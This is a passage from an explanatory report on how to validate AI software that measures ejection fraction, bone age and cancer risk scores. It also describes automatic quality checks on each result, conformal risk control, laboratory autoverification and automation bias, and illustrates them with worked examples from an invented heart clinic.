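For ejection fraction, the best available reference standard is usually cardiac MRI. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Continuous Quantification of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction* reviewed 108 studies, of which only seven compared the software with MRI. Nearly all the others used another ultrasound measurement, often a single value from a clinical report. These comparisons show how closely the software reproduces a human's ultrasound measurement, including any errors in it. Half the studies also drew on the same two public datasets, so the 108 studies provide much less independent evidence than they would if each had used separate data.

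Bone age has no equivalent of MRI. In *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*, Martin, Calder and colleagues (2022) define a child's true bone age as the average rating that very many experts would give the X-ray. They tested version 3 of BoneXpert on 200 X-rays that six people had rated independently. The software's root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 0.45 years against the average of the six ratings. It was 0.62 and 0.68 years against single routine ratings in two larger collections.

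The software looks worse in those collections largely because one person's rating is a noisier reference. If the errors of the software and the raters are independent, their squares add up:

observed error² = software error² + reference error²

The six ratings of an X-ray had a standard deviation of 0.68 years. Martin and colleagues put the error of the average rating at 0.31 years, which leaves an error of √(0.45² − 0.31²) = 0.33 years for the software. Their formula, 0.68/√6, gives 0.28 years instead, which raises the software's error to 0.35 years. Either figure is little more than half of what a comparison with one rater would suggest. But the subtraction can't remove an error that all the raters share, and software trained on human ratings may well share it too.

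A single bad human rating can make a software estimate look seriously wrong. In *Automated bone age assessment in rare pediatric growth disorders*, Skaf, Fardipour and colleagues (2026) tested Deeplasia, a free program, on children with hormonal and inherited diseases. One rater gave a child with early puberty a bone age of 156 months and another gave 39 months. Deeplasia's estimate was 155 months. The reference standard was the average of the two ratings, 97.5 months, so the estimate counted as an error of almost five years.

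One remedy is to have new raters review every disputed case. Martin and colleagues had three people re-rate 121 X-rays on which BoneXpert and the original rater differed by at least 1.8 years, without showing them the earlier results. BoneXpert differed from the average of the new ratings by more than 1.5 years in six cases, while the original raters did so in 72. This method can't find X-rays that the software and the rater both got wrong in the same direction. The 121 X-rays were also used to train the software, and one of the researchers works for its maker.

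Researchers can also test people and software against the same reference. Skaf and colleagues compared each rater, and then Deeplasia, with the average of the remaining raters. In the group with hormonal and other syndromes, Deeplasia's average error was 6.3 to 7.1 months, and the raters' was 8.4 to 9.7 months. The study's raters ranged from medical students to senior specialists, so the result doesn't show that Deeplasia is more accurate than the best of them.

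*Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* takes a similar approach to ejection fraction, using a coefficient that is negative when software differs from human readers less than the readers differ from each other. The coefficient was −0.39 for scans from full-size machines, so the software was interchangeable with a human reader, but its correlation with the human measurements was only 0.61. Interchangeability is a useful standard where the alternative is one reader, but it is a low standard if readers often disagree.

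### Agreement with the reference standard

Correlation shows whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they match. Software that measured every ejection fraction 10 points too low would have a perfect correlation of 1.0 with the reference standard, but patients with a true value of 45% would be measured at 35% and referred for a defibrillator.

A wider range of patients raises the correlation. Schön, Meißner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond chronological age*, compared a program from the company Gleamer with radiologists' reports on 1,516 children aged 3 to 16 and found a correlation of 0.98. Any method that can tell a small child's hand from a teenager's will produce a high correlation in such a group. The radiologists' figures were 2.3 months higher on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 9.2 months. The limits of agreement therefore ran from about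 16 months below the program's figure to 20 months above it, which is far too wide for many decisions about one child.

A reported correlation can also be inconsistent with the rest of the data. *AI-Assisted LVEF Assessment Using a Handheld Ultrasound Device* compared automated ejection fractions with cardiac MRI in 49 patients and reported a correlation of 0.99, with limits of agreement from −12 to +14 points. Both figures can be right only if the patients' ejection fractions had a standard deviation of more than 35 points, but half the patients were between 52% and 64% on MRI. The limits are more believable because they are similar to those in other studies.

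A small average error can also hide large errors in individual patients. In *Fully automated artificial intelligence–based echocardiographic analysis substantially reduces workflow time*, a pilot study of 40 patients, the software's average error was 0.00 points, with limits of agreement of −10.4 to +10.4. The software passed the study's main accuracy test, which required the average error to be convincingly below 3 points. Software that was 10 points too high in 20 patients and 10 points too low in the other 20 would also have passed.

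Bias and limits of agreement together describe measurement error more fully. Suppose the invented clinic's software has a bias of −2 points and a random error with a standard deviation of 6 points. The limits of agreement are then −2 ± 1.96 × 6, or about −13.8 to +9.8 points.

The errors in this invented example are slightly smaller than some found in real programs. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes a program tested on more than 14,000 heart ultrasound studies. Its bias was −1.8 points, with limits of agreement 14.9 points either side, which implies a standard deviation of 7.6. The errors varied more in poor images, which are likely to be common in a clinic where nurses have had only brief training.

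The clinic should also plot each difference against the ejection fraction, because software can be accurate in healthy hearts and inaccurate in weak ones. The FDA recommends stating the uncertainty across the software's whole operating range. Few of the 108 studies in the review reported agreement separately for different ranges of ejection fraction. For this clinic, the limits of agreement for ejection fractions between 25% and 45% matter far more than the overall limits.

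### Repeatability

The FDA defines repeatability as precision under the same conditions over a short period, and reproducibility as precision when conditions such as the site, device or operator change. Testing either properly requires scanning the patient again, because most programs will return the same number if run twice on one clip. In *Fully automated analysis of cardiotoxicity surveillance echocardiograms*, patients had two ultrasound scans on one day and some also had two MRI scans, so the researchers could compare the precision of the software, human experts and MRI.

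The repeatability coefficient comes from the standard deviation of repeated measurements in one patient:

repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × √2 × within-patient standard deviation = 2.77 × within-patient standard deviation

If the within-patient standard deviation in the invented clinic is 5 points, the repeatability coefficient is about 14. A fall from 50% to 40% may therefore be noise. Among patients whose hearts had not changed, about 8% would show a fall of 10 points or more at the second scan.

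During cancer treatment that can damage the heart, a fall in ejection fraction may lead doctors to stop an effective drug, so the clinic should test the measurement under the conditions in which it will be used. If different nurses will do a patient's first and second scans, the test should also use different nurses for the two scans.

Good repeatability does not rule out bias, since software can repeat the same error every time. In the clinic, the random error against the reference standard has a standard deviation of 6 points, but repeated scans of one patient have a standard deviation of only 5. The remaining error, with a standard deviation of √(6² − 5²) = 3.3 points, differs between patients but stays the same from scan to scan. For example, an unusually shaped heart could cause the same error on every scan.

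### Wrong decisions at the threshold

The clinic can now work out how often the software will put a patient on the wrong side of 35%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of a measurement at or below 35% depends on how many standard deviations separate 35% from the patient's true value plus the bias. For a true value of 38% and no bias, the distance is 3 points, or half the standard deviation of 6 points, and the probability is about 31%.

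| True ejection fraction (invented clinic) | Correct decision | Chance of measuring 35% or below, no bias | Same, with a bias of −2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | Refer | 69% | 80% |
| 38% | Don't refer | 31% | 43% |
| 45% | Don't refer | 5% | 9% |
| 55% | Don't refer | Under 0.1% | 0.1% |

For a patient whose true value is 38%, a bias of 2 points raises the chance of a wrong referral from 31% to 43%, even though the bias is small compared with limits of agreement more than 20 points wide. The same bias reduces missed referrals. For a patient whose true value is 32%, the chance of being missed falls from 31% to 20%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the harm from an unnecessary referral compares with the harm from a missed one.

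Averaging two scans reduces the part of the error that varies from scan to scan, but not the 3.3 points that stay the same. The total error falls from 6 points to about 4.8. Without bias, the chance of wrongly referring a patient whose true value is 38% falls only from 31% to 27%.

The overall rate of wrong decisions also depends on the mix of patients. If unbiased software measures 100 patients, 90 with a true value of 55% and 10 with 38%, about three will get the wrong decision. If 50 have 55% and 50 have 38%, about 15 will. A manufacturer can therefore report a very low rate by testing mostly patients with healthy hearts.

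Some wrong decisions do more harm than others. A patient at 36% differs very little from one at 35%, and doctors could reasonably treat them alike, but referring a patient at 45% is a clear mistake. The clinic should list the wrong decisions from both the software and its present method by their distance from the threshold, since human readers make errors near 35% too. The review of 108 studies concluded that the published evidence supports automated ejection fraction as a measurement for an expert to check. The evidence does not support using the software alone when one value near a threshold decides something such as eligibility for a device, although some programs had limits within 10 points.

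### Diseases, patient groups and scanners

An overall error figure can hide a group of patients for whom the software works badly. In Schön and colleagues' data, the program matched the radiologist exactly in 61% of children with orthopaedic problems, 44% of those with genetic or hormonal disorders and 41% of those with cancer. The rate was lowest, at 27% (10 of 37), in children with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a hormonal disease that can speed up bone growth. In that group, the program's readings averaged about seven months below the radiologists'.

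Disease may not explain all of this. The orthopaedic patients averaged almost 14 years old and the cancer patients about 9, and the differences were smaller in older children generally. The reference standard was also one radiologist's report per child, written with knowledge of the child's age and diagnosis, so some of the disagreement will be the radiologist's error.

Skaf and colleagues also found large differences between diseases, but the pattern was different. Deeplasia's average error ranged from 3.9 months in one inherited storage disease to 9.5 months in a closely related one, though they had only 24 and 19 X-rays of these diseases. Within the group with hormonal and other syndromes, pseudohypoparathyroidism, a rare hormonal disorder, had the largest error, at 9.1 months, and the most disagreement between raters. For congenital adrenal hyperplasia, the error was 5.8 months, slightly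 better than for that group as a whole. A hospital therefore can't assume that bone age software in general is safe or unsafe for a particular disease, and has to test the program it intends to use.

Measurement error can depend on the combination of ethnicity and sex. Martin and colleagues found an RMS error of 0.75 years in African American girls, compared with 0.48 to 0.52 years in girls from the three other ethnic groups in the same dataset. In African American boys the error was 0.54 years, about the same as in other boys. Separate analyses by ethnicity and by sex would have understated the error in African American girls by pooling them with groups that had smaller errors.

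A program's performance also needs to be compared across imaging equipment. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* ran four programs on 112,621 mammograms from two English-style screening sites, one using Philips machines and the other GE. One of the four performed significantly differently at the two sites. A hospital that replaces its scanner can't know in advance whether its own program's performance will change.

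### Repeating the test on local cases

The FDA warns that uncertainty measured under controlled conditions will probably be smaller than in clinical use. Each hospital therefore needs to test the measurement on its own patients, even when the published results are good.

Martin and colleagues found that version 3 of BoneXpert measured bone age more accurately than its predecessor, with the RMS error falling from 0.72 to 0.62 years. Maratova, Zemkova and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive validation study of the latest version of BoneXpert*, then ran both versions on 1,285 X-rays from a hospital in Prague. Most results improved there too. But in boys, with the most widely used atlas, the average difference from the Prague raters rose from zero to 0.39 years, and the share of X-rays with a difference of more than one year rose from 6.2% to 12.8%. The raters might be at fault rather than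 the software. Even so, doctors who were used to the old version would have seen boys' measured bone ages rise by an average of nearly five months after the upgrade.

Testing bone age programs on equal numbers of children of each age gives uncommon ages a proper test, but the overall error then doesn't describe a hospital's usual patients. In *External Validation of Deeplasia for Automated Bone Age Assessment*, Pape, Pfäffle and colleagues (2026) compared five programs at a hospital in Leipzig. From 5,612 X-rays, the hospital had drawn nine boys and nine girls at random for each year of age, 306 children in all, and three experts had rated each X-ray. For this reason, Pape and colleagues separately analysed the ages that make up 90% of the hospital's examinations. They found no significant difference between the programs in that range, but cautioned that this doesn't prove the programs are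 equivalent. Even the narrowest limits of agreement in the full comparison spanned about two years from bottom to top.

Validation should also count missing results. One of the five programs gave no result for 62 of the 306 children, largely because it doesn't accept children under three. Rejecting unsuitable images can be a safety feature, as it is in BoneXpert, but it makes the remaining results look better. Only a quarter of the studies in the ejection fraction review reported how often the software produced a measurement. Many studies calculated agreement only for patients whom both methods could measure, who are likely to be the easier ones.

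The invented clinic might scan 100 of its own patients and send each for cardiac MRI on the same day, choosing at least 50 whose ejection fraction is likely to be between 25% and 45%. With a random error of 6 points, 100 patients would be enough to estimate the bias to within about 1.2 points and each limit of agreement to within about 2. The rate of wrong decisions would be less certain. If the AI measurement placed 15 of the 50 borderline patients on the wrong side of the threshold, the true rate could be from about 19% to 44%. A test of 20 patients would be nearly useless for estimating this rate. The clinic will also have to repeat the test after launch, because software, equipment and patients change.

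### Scores with no visible counterpart

Researchers validate a risk score against what later happens to patients, and they test two properties, calibration and discrimination.

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. *Evaluating mammographic density′s contribution to improve a breast cancer risk model* measures it by dividing the expected number of cancers by the observed number. If a model estimates a five-year risk of 2% for each of 1,000 women, the expected number is 20. If only 10 cancers occur in those five years, the ratio is 2, which means the model predicted twice the actual risk.

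Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who later develops the disease has a higher score than one who doesn't. A score no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The four mammogram programs had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.72, and about a fifth of the future cancers were among patients with the top 4% of scores from the best programs. Doubling every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged but push many more patients over a treatment threshold. A score that guides treatment therefore needs good calibration as well as discrimination.

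The American company Artera sells ArteraAI Prostate, software that computes a prostate cancer score from digitised biopsy slides. The FDA authorised it in a new category of device for predicting cancer outcomes from images, after a study of 886 patients. The score clearly discriminated well between patients, as the cancer had spread within ten years in 3.3% of those classed as low risk and 28.1% of those classed as high risk. It may be less well calibrated for some patients, because among those classed as low risk, the cancer had spread in 9.0% of African American men and 2.9% of other men. The study included only 72 African American men, too few to be sure of the difference, but a doctor who told an African American man classed as low risk that his risk was 3% could be badly wrong.

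A score also has to be repeatable. The best published detail on this concerns Artera's similar product for breast cancer. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, three laboratories each scanned slides from 50 tumours on five days. On one scanner model, 47 of the 50 tumours fell into the same risk category all 15 times. One borderline tumour was scored low risk in every scan at one laboratory, high risk in every scan at another, and a mix of the two at the third.

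The risk percentages on the breast report come from the 1,271 patients in the study that validated the score. They are therefore bound to be well calibrated in those patients, and an independent check needs a different group. The percentages may also be less accurate for some patients. Among patients whom the software classed as high risk, the FDA found that cancer had spread within ten years in 20.1% of white patients but 6.4% of African American patients, though the second figure is based on only four cases.

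Even a well-calibrated risk score doesn't show which treatment to give, because a patient at high risk may gain nothing from a particular drug. The best evidence comes from randomised trials in which researchers can compare the drug's effect in patients with high and low scores. *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* made this comparison for a short course of hormone therapy alongside radiotherapy, and concluded that most men at intermediate risk did not benefit from the hormone therapy.

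In *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy*, Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,137 men with high-risk prostate cancer from two trials of abiraterone, a drug that adds to the effect of hormone therapy. Among the 268 men with the highest scores, 81% of those who received abiraterone were alive without metastases after five years, compared with 62% of those who didn't. Among the other 869, the figures were 84% with abiraterone and 82% without it.

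A drug that lowered everyone's risk by the same proportion would also help high-risk men most in absolute terms. Parker and colleagues therefore tested whether the proportional effect differed. Abiraterone reduced the rate of metastasis or death by 53% in the high-score group and by 17% in the lower-score group. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. The researchers used a fixed version of the score and a threshold from earlier work, which makes a chance finding less likely. But they planned the analysis after the trials, and Artera helped to pay for it, according to the Institute of Cancer Research. In the lower-score group, the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 37%, so they don't prove that those men can safely go without the drug.

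This version of the score combines the slides with the patient's age, tumour stage and a blood test, while the FDA-authorised version uses the slides alone. A hospital can't take evidence of treatment benefit for one version as evidence for the other.

Doctors already change treatment because of such scores. In *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*, Wegener, Ng and colleagues (2026) recorded what 200 Australian men and their doctors decided about hormone therapy before and after seeing an Artera report. The decision changed in 55 cases (27.5%). Of the 74 men who had chosen hormone therapy, 52 decided against it, and three of the other 126 decided to have it.

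The report indicated a likely benefit from hormone therapy for 30 men, but 17 of them did not receive it, mostly because their overall risk of metastasis was low, which may well be sensible. The men also had more modern radiotherapy than most of the patients whose data went into the score, and stronger radiation may reduce the benefit of adding hormone therapy. Artera was a partner in the study. The study has not yet reported how the men's cancers progressed, and it has no control group, so longer follow-up alone can't show whether the men who gave up hormone therapy did as well as they would have with it.

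## Automatic checks on each result

Validation shows how often the software is likely to be wrong, but not which patients will get wrong measurements. Automatic checks test each measurement and hold back any that appear wrong before a clinician acts on them. A check can fail by releasing a wrong measurement or by holding back a correct one, and a hospital needs to know how often each happens.

Suppose the invented heart clinic scans 1,000 patients and 50 of the ejection fractions are badly wrong. An automatic check catches 90% of the wrong ones and also flags 10% of the good ones.

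| Invented clinic, 1,000 scans | Wrong numbers | Good numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Released | 5 | 855 | 860 |

The check reduces the share of released numbers that are wrong from 5% to 0.6%, but staff have to review 140 scans and find nothing wrong with 95 of them. If only 5 of the 1,000 numbers were wrong before the check, it would still flag about 104 scans, and staff would review more than 20 for each error they found.

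The catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. A check that finds every blurred image will miss a scan filed under the wrong patient, so a hospital needs several checks, each aimed at a different step between the scan and the measurement.

### Image quality and header data

The simplest check that software can make before measuring a scan is whether the header is complete. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025), which is Croatian guidance for blood laboratories, bars the automatic release of any result that lacks the patient's age or sex. Bone age software needs the same rule for sex, although the rule would not detect an incorrect entry, such as a girl recorded as male.

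A more ambitious check compares the header with the image. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (Avci, Borges and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from 169,634 brain MRI scans taken at two London hospital trusts. The program converts each image into one list of numbers and the scanner settings in its header into another. It is trained to make the two lists similar when the image and settings match, so a large difference between them suggests that the header is wrong.

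The researchers then falsified half of the headers in a test set. For large errors, such as a time in the wrong unit or a missing scanner name, the AUC was between 0.976 and 0.997, meaning a false header almost always scored worse than a true one. Subtle errors and omissions were harder to detect. The program checks settings such as the scanner model and the timing of the scan, so a correct scan under the wrong patient's name would pass.

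Avci and colleagues also trained the program to recognise artefacts. In a test on scans of people who had moved on instruction, it correctly passed 96% of the clean scans, which amounts to 40 false alarms per 1,000. A sharp image can still show the wrong view of the heart.

### Fit to the validated population

A good-quality scan may still come from a patient unlike those in the validation studies. The software can enforce limits set by its maker, such as a minimum age, or reject a scan that looks too different from its training scans. Without such checks, a program may return a measurement for almost any image. Martin and colleagues cite a test in which a bone age program gave ages for shoulder and chest X-rays and displayed no warning.

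Software needs to enforce its own written limits. The previous version of BoneXpert did not cover boys with a bone age below about 2.5 years. It rejected most of their X-rays but not all, so users had to avoid submitting the rest. Version 3 removes this problem by covering newborns.

These checks work only when the difference shows in the image or the header. An artery that has been narrow for years can produce a perfusion map much like that of a new stroke. A hospital could also have the software search the patient's record for relevant diagnoses, but that would miss undiagnosed conditions.

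### How BoneXpert refuses an X-ray

BoneXpert's self-rejection is unusually well documented, though mostly by people connected with its maker. Martin and colleagues, one of whom works for Visiana, describe how version 3 decides whether to give a bone age:

1. The software outlines 21 long bones in the fingers, palm and wrist. It drops any bone whose shape or density doesn't fit what it learned in training.
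2. It rates each remaining bone separately, and each rating is an estimate of the bone age of the whole hand.
3. It drops any bone whose rating is too far from the average. The limit is 2.4 years for bone ages above 7 and narrows steadily to 1.2 years at birth.
4. It refuses the image if fewer than eight bones remain.
5. It scores the sharpness of the edges of three bones in the palm. X-rays on film average between 5 and 6.5, and the software refuses an image that scores below 4 or above 13.
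6. It refuses an almost mature hand if it has dropped the radius, the larger forearm bone on the thumb side, because no other bone keeps changing until the end of growth.

The minimum of eight bones is a compromise between safety and the number of refusals, and the researchers say that any value from 5 to 11 would have been reasonable. The method works because the hand has many bones that mature together, so the software can discard several and still have enough. A heart has only one left ventricle, so the invented clinic's software would have to compare several heartbeats or views instead, and an error in recognising the ventricle could affect all of them.

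Among 14,036 X-rays from two American hospitals, version 3 rejected 59 (0.4%) because too few bones remained. It rejected another 80 as too sharp and four because they had no usable radius, for a total of 1.0%. Hospitals can avoid most of the "too sharp" rejections by turning down the edge enhancement in their X-ray processing. Rejections for too few bones usually involved abnormal bones, a badly placed hand or a poor image. In 96% of hands, at least 19 of the 21 bones remained, well above the minimum.

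The evidence on errors that got through comes from a different collection, the 8,250 accepted X-rays from Tübingen that included the 121 disputed cases. Re-rating those cases showed that six software results and 72 manual ratings were more than 1.5 years off. The six software errors amount to 0.07% of the collection, but this is a minimum because nobody re-rated the other 8,129 X-rays. The three people who did the re-rating also co-wrote the paper.

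The low count of large errors doesn't show how much the self-rejection contributed. An accurate program would make few large errors even if it never refused an image, and the study doesn't report how wrong the measurements from the refused images would have been. In terms of the 1,000-scan example, we know what share of scans BoneXpert flags but not what share of errors it catches.

The third step compares the bones of one hand with each other, so it can't detect an error that shifts the results for all of them together, such as one caused by the wrong sex in the header.

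Self-rejection also guards only against wrong measurements, so a program can accept an X-ray that shows signs of disease. Martin and colleagues show a girl's hand X-ray that was accepted using nine bones, although the hand's appearance suggested a genetic disorder that needed investigation. Her bone age could be correct even if the disorder went unnoticed. In the 2022 survey by Thodberg and colleagues, 60% of the radiologists said they still looked at the X-ray for signs of disease. They rarely disagreed with the bone age, and 40% had never overruled it. A program could alert the treating doctor to cases like the girl's by reporting how many bones it had dropped.

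### Quality of the segmentation

For most organs, the software has a single outline and no expert outline to compare it with, so one solution is to generate a substitute. Marcianò, Chaptoukaev and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs*, trained a program on expert outlines so that it learned what a plausible one looks like. Given a scan and the outline being checked, the program draws its own version and measures how well the two overlap.

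The usual measure of overlap is the Dice score, which is twice the shared area or volume divided by the sum of the two areas or volumes. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Across 12 datasets, the program's estimated Dice scores correlated with the true ones at 0.89, and the average error was 0.12. An outline with a true score of 0.90 could therefore easily get an estimate of 0.78. The estimates are accurate enough to find an outline around the wrong organ, but not to separate good outlines from slightly faulty ones. In most of the tests, the researchers had artificially damaged correct outlines by shrinking them, cutting holes in them or adding stray blobs, and real segmentation errors may be less obvious.

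Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the Dice score would miss some errors that matter. Suppose a patient in the invented clinic has a ventricle that holds 120 mL when full and 78 mL when empty, an ejection fraction of 35%. The software outlines the full ventricle correctly but leaves out 10% of the empty one, which gives about 70 mL. The faulty outline has a Dice score of about 0.95, which most people would call excellent, but the calculated ejection fraction is 41.5%, so the patient doesn't get the referral for a defibrillator.

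### Good-looking results from failed steps

A check on the final outline or map can also miss a failure earlier in the processing. Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Deployment and Analytical Implications of Structured Quality Control*, looked for such failures in 18,328 diffusion MRI scans of 10,806 people from nine research collections. Diffusion MRI traces the brain's nerve fibres through the movement of water. Trained raters inspected the output of seven processing programs, several of which use other programs' results, and recorded whether each output and everything it relied on had passed.

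Some outputs looked acceptable although an earlier step had failed. In one case, the map of connections between brain regions looked normal, but most of the image volumes had faulty slices through the middle of the brain. In another, a nerve tract looked right although the software had corrected the scan with a badly made synthetic image. Kim and colleagues call the proportion of such cases "non-trivial" but give no overall percentage. Only one rater judged each output, so some may have been wrongly passed or failed.

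One of the seven programs estimates the brain's age from its white matter and returns a single number, so the raters could judge the result only from the steps before it. A clinician who receives an unreviewed measurement is in the same position. The software should therefore record a pass or fail at every step and withhold the number if any essential step fails, however reasonable the number looks.

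### Uncertainty of the number

Software can estimate its own uncertainty by measuring one scan in several slightly different ways and comparing the answers. If the answers vary widely, it holds the result. Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, used three separate programs for this. The programs outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and each gives every voxel a probability of belonging to it. The researchers averaged the three probabilities into one value, *p*, and calculated the entropy:

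entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when all three programs give a voxel a probability of 1, or all give it 0, and is highest, at 1, when *p* is 0.5. If two programs give a voxel a probability of 1 of belonging to the hippocampus and the third gives it 0, *p* is 0.67 and the entropy is 0.92. The average entropy across the region serves as a warning score for the scan.

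The researchers tested this on 59 patients with expert outlines and counted an outline as failed if its Dice score was below 0.82. They chose the cut-off for the warning score using 30% of the outlines and tested it on the other 70%. The filter caught 91.7% of the failures but sent up to 35% of cases to review. They estimated that 100 scans would produce about 35 flags, with 15 true failures and 20 false alarms.

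These figures imply that the filter would cut the share of released outlines that are failures from about 17% to about 2%. It catches about the same share of errors as the check in the 1,000-scan example but flags nearly a quarter of good results, more than twice the share flagged there. The study had only 59 patients, so both rates could be quite different elsewhere. The researchers also chose a separate cut-off for each of their three patient groups, so a new hospital would need its own set of expert outlines to choose one.

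Uncertainty matters most near a treatment threshold. The invented clinic could hold for review every ejection fraction whose true value might lie on the other side of 35% because of random error. With a standard deviation of 6 points and no bias, it would hold everything from about 23% to 47%. The rule would be safe, but it would send to review nearly all the patients for whom the clinic wanted the software's help.

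A program can also report low uncertainty where it is wrong. Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026), in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, found that uncertainty is concentrated along the edge of an outline. When a program misses a whole lesion, it may show no uncertainty there. In their skin images, the most uncertain 10% of each picture covered only 21% of the wrong pixels away from the outline. A second network, trained to predict errors, covered 53%.

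### Conformal risk control

Paul and colleagues wanted to help a reviewer find the errors in an outline without inspecting the whole image. Their second network estimates each pixel's risk of being wrong, and the software highlights pixels whose risk is above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off using conformal risk control, which limits the share of errors that the highlights miss, here to no more than 20%.

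The researchers took a set of images with expert outlines and calculated *m*, the share of wrong pixels that the highlights missed in each image that contained errors. They then lowered the cut-off until

(*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.20

where *n* is the number of those images. The added 1 stands for one more image in which the highlights miss everything, and it makes the method more cautious when there are few images to learn from.

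The guarantee means that if the hospital repeats the whole procedure many times on new images, the highlights will miss at most 20% of the wrong pixels on average. It doesn't apply to individual patients, and the highlights might miss all the errors in one patient's image. It also assumes that the new images come from the same kinds of patients and scanners as the calibration images, the images are independent of each other, and nobody has changed the segmentation program since calibration. The researchers couldn't confirm independence for their breast ultrasound images, because some women had several images and the dataset doesn't identify the women.

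A method can also meet its target on average while missing many of the errors that matter most. Most wrong pixels lie along the outline, where a reviewer would look anyway. With a single cut-off for the whole image, the method met its 20% target overall but missed 32% of the errors away from the outline in skin images and 36% in breast ultrasound. Separate cut-offs for the two regions reduced these figures to 19% and 21%, but increased the highlighted area from 9.8% to 11.4% of the image for skin and from 15.1% to 20.0% for ultrasound.

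The guarantee failed on 200 skin images of different patients from another collection, where the highlights missed 26% of the errors away from the outline. Resetting the cut-offs with 100 of those images brought the average share missed in the rest back below 20%. A hospital would therefore need expert outlines of its own scans before relying on the guarantee. The highlights also help only once somebody opens the image, so they can speed up review of a flagged scan but can't protect a patient whose measurement the software has already released.

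### How laboratories release blood results

Some medical laboratories already release most blood results without anyone looking at them. Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes a Turkish university hospital that runs about 270,000 tests a month. Its software released 71% of individual results automatically. Only 21% of tubes needed no specialist review, presumably because most tubes supply several tests and a specialist has to step in if even one result is held.

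The software holds a result if the analyser gives a warning, the sample seems unsuitable, or the value is outside set limits. It also stops automatic release if the analyser measures a control sample of known content incorrectly. A dangerously abnormal value always goes to a specialist, even if nothing suggests an error, which Rimac and colleagues also recommend.

Other rules compare a patient's results with each other. Direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it can't be larger. High potassium with low calcium suggests that a chemical from another type of tube has contaminated the sample, even if each value is believable alone. Stroke software could use a similar rule and hold back an infarct core result of 0 mL whenever the plain CT shows extensive damage. That would catch some of the false zeros that appear when blood has returned to dead tissue.

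### Comparison with earlier values

Laboratories also compare each result with the patient's previous one, which they call a delta check. According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it in 1974 to find samples that belonged to someone else. Çinpolat's laboratory uses the last result from the past 90 days and calculates the largest change that it will release as

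limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_W²)

where CV_A is the variation of the measurement and CV_W is the natural variation within one person, both in per cent. This is the repeatability coefficient with the patient's natural variation added. The limits range from 5% for sodium to more than 100% for direct bilirubin.

A delta check finds swapped samples best when each person's results stay steady but differ from other people's. Rimac and colleagues measure this by dividing the variation within a person by the variation between people. The ratio is 0.27 for creatinine, a good candidate, and 0.74 for potassium, a poor one. They suggest comparing routine hospital results over only two to five days, because a longer gap leaves more time for real changes.

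The choice of limit also affects the workload. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* tested two limits on 47,887 results from a long-term blood sugar test. A limit of 8.5% of the previous value held 1.2% of results for review, while a fixed limit of 0.5 percentage points held 4.6%.

In the invented heart clinic, the repeatability coefficient is about 14 points, so the software could hold any ejection fraction that has changed by more than that. Suppose the nurse puts another patient's scan in the file. The check will catch the mistake about 90% of the time if the two patients' true values differ by 25 points, but only about a third of the time if they differ by 10. It will also hold results from about 5% of patients whose hearts haven't changed, and from many whose hearts have suddenly become weaker. Patients in the second group may need treatment quickly,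 so a held result must not simply wait in a queue.

The check can't detect an error that recurs at every scan, such as one caused by an unusually shaped heart. It also doesn't help at a first visit, and few stroke patients have an earlier infarct core measurement for comparison.

Blood laboratories test their rules before relying on them. Çinpolat's laboratory first fed in simulated results on both sides of each limit, then real and deliberately contaminated samples. For about six months, the software marked which results it could release, and the laboratory compared its marks with about 1.3 million live results, turning on automatic release as each test passed. An imaging department could copy this trial period. The study measured how fast results reached doctors but not how many wrong results the rules released. The share of results that took too long fell only from 6.4% to 5.8%. Rimac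 and colleagues add that staff must be able to stop automatic release at any time.

### Agreement with a second program

A hospital can also run a second program on the scan and hold the result if the two disagree about treatment. In the EXTEND trial and the Korean study of stroke software, programs disagreed about treatment for about one patient in eight. At that rate, a hospital would have to review about 125 of every 1,000 scans. Disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong, if either is.

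Agreement between two programs is weak evidence that a measurement is correct if both are prone to the same error. Any program that infers the infarct core from blood flow may falsely report the same core volume of zero. Two programs that read the same wrong pixel size from the header will both get the volume wrong. The programs in the hippocampus study used different methods and training data, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

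The same problem limits any combination of checks. Suppose the invented clinic adds a second check that also catches 90% of wrong numbers and flags 10% of good ones. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, staff will review about 230 of every 1,000 scans instead of 140, and the clinic will release an average of one wrong number in every 2,000 scans instead of ten. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, the clinic will still release all ten, and the extra reviews will find no more wrong numbers.

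## How well people catch wrong measurements

Automatic checks send doubtful measurements to a person, and some hospitals have a person look at every measurement. Either arrangement protects patients only if that person notices the errors. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it, makes errors harder to notice. So does *anchoring*, the tendency to keep one's own estimate close to the first number one sees, whether it came from a machine or a colleague.

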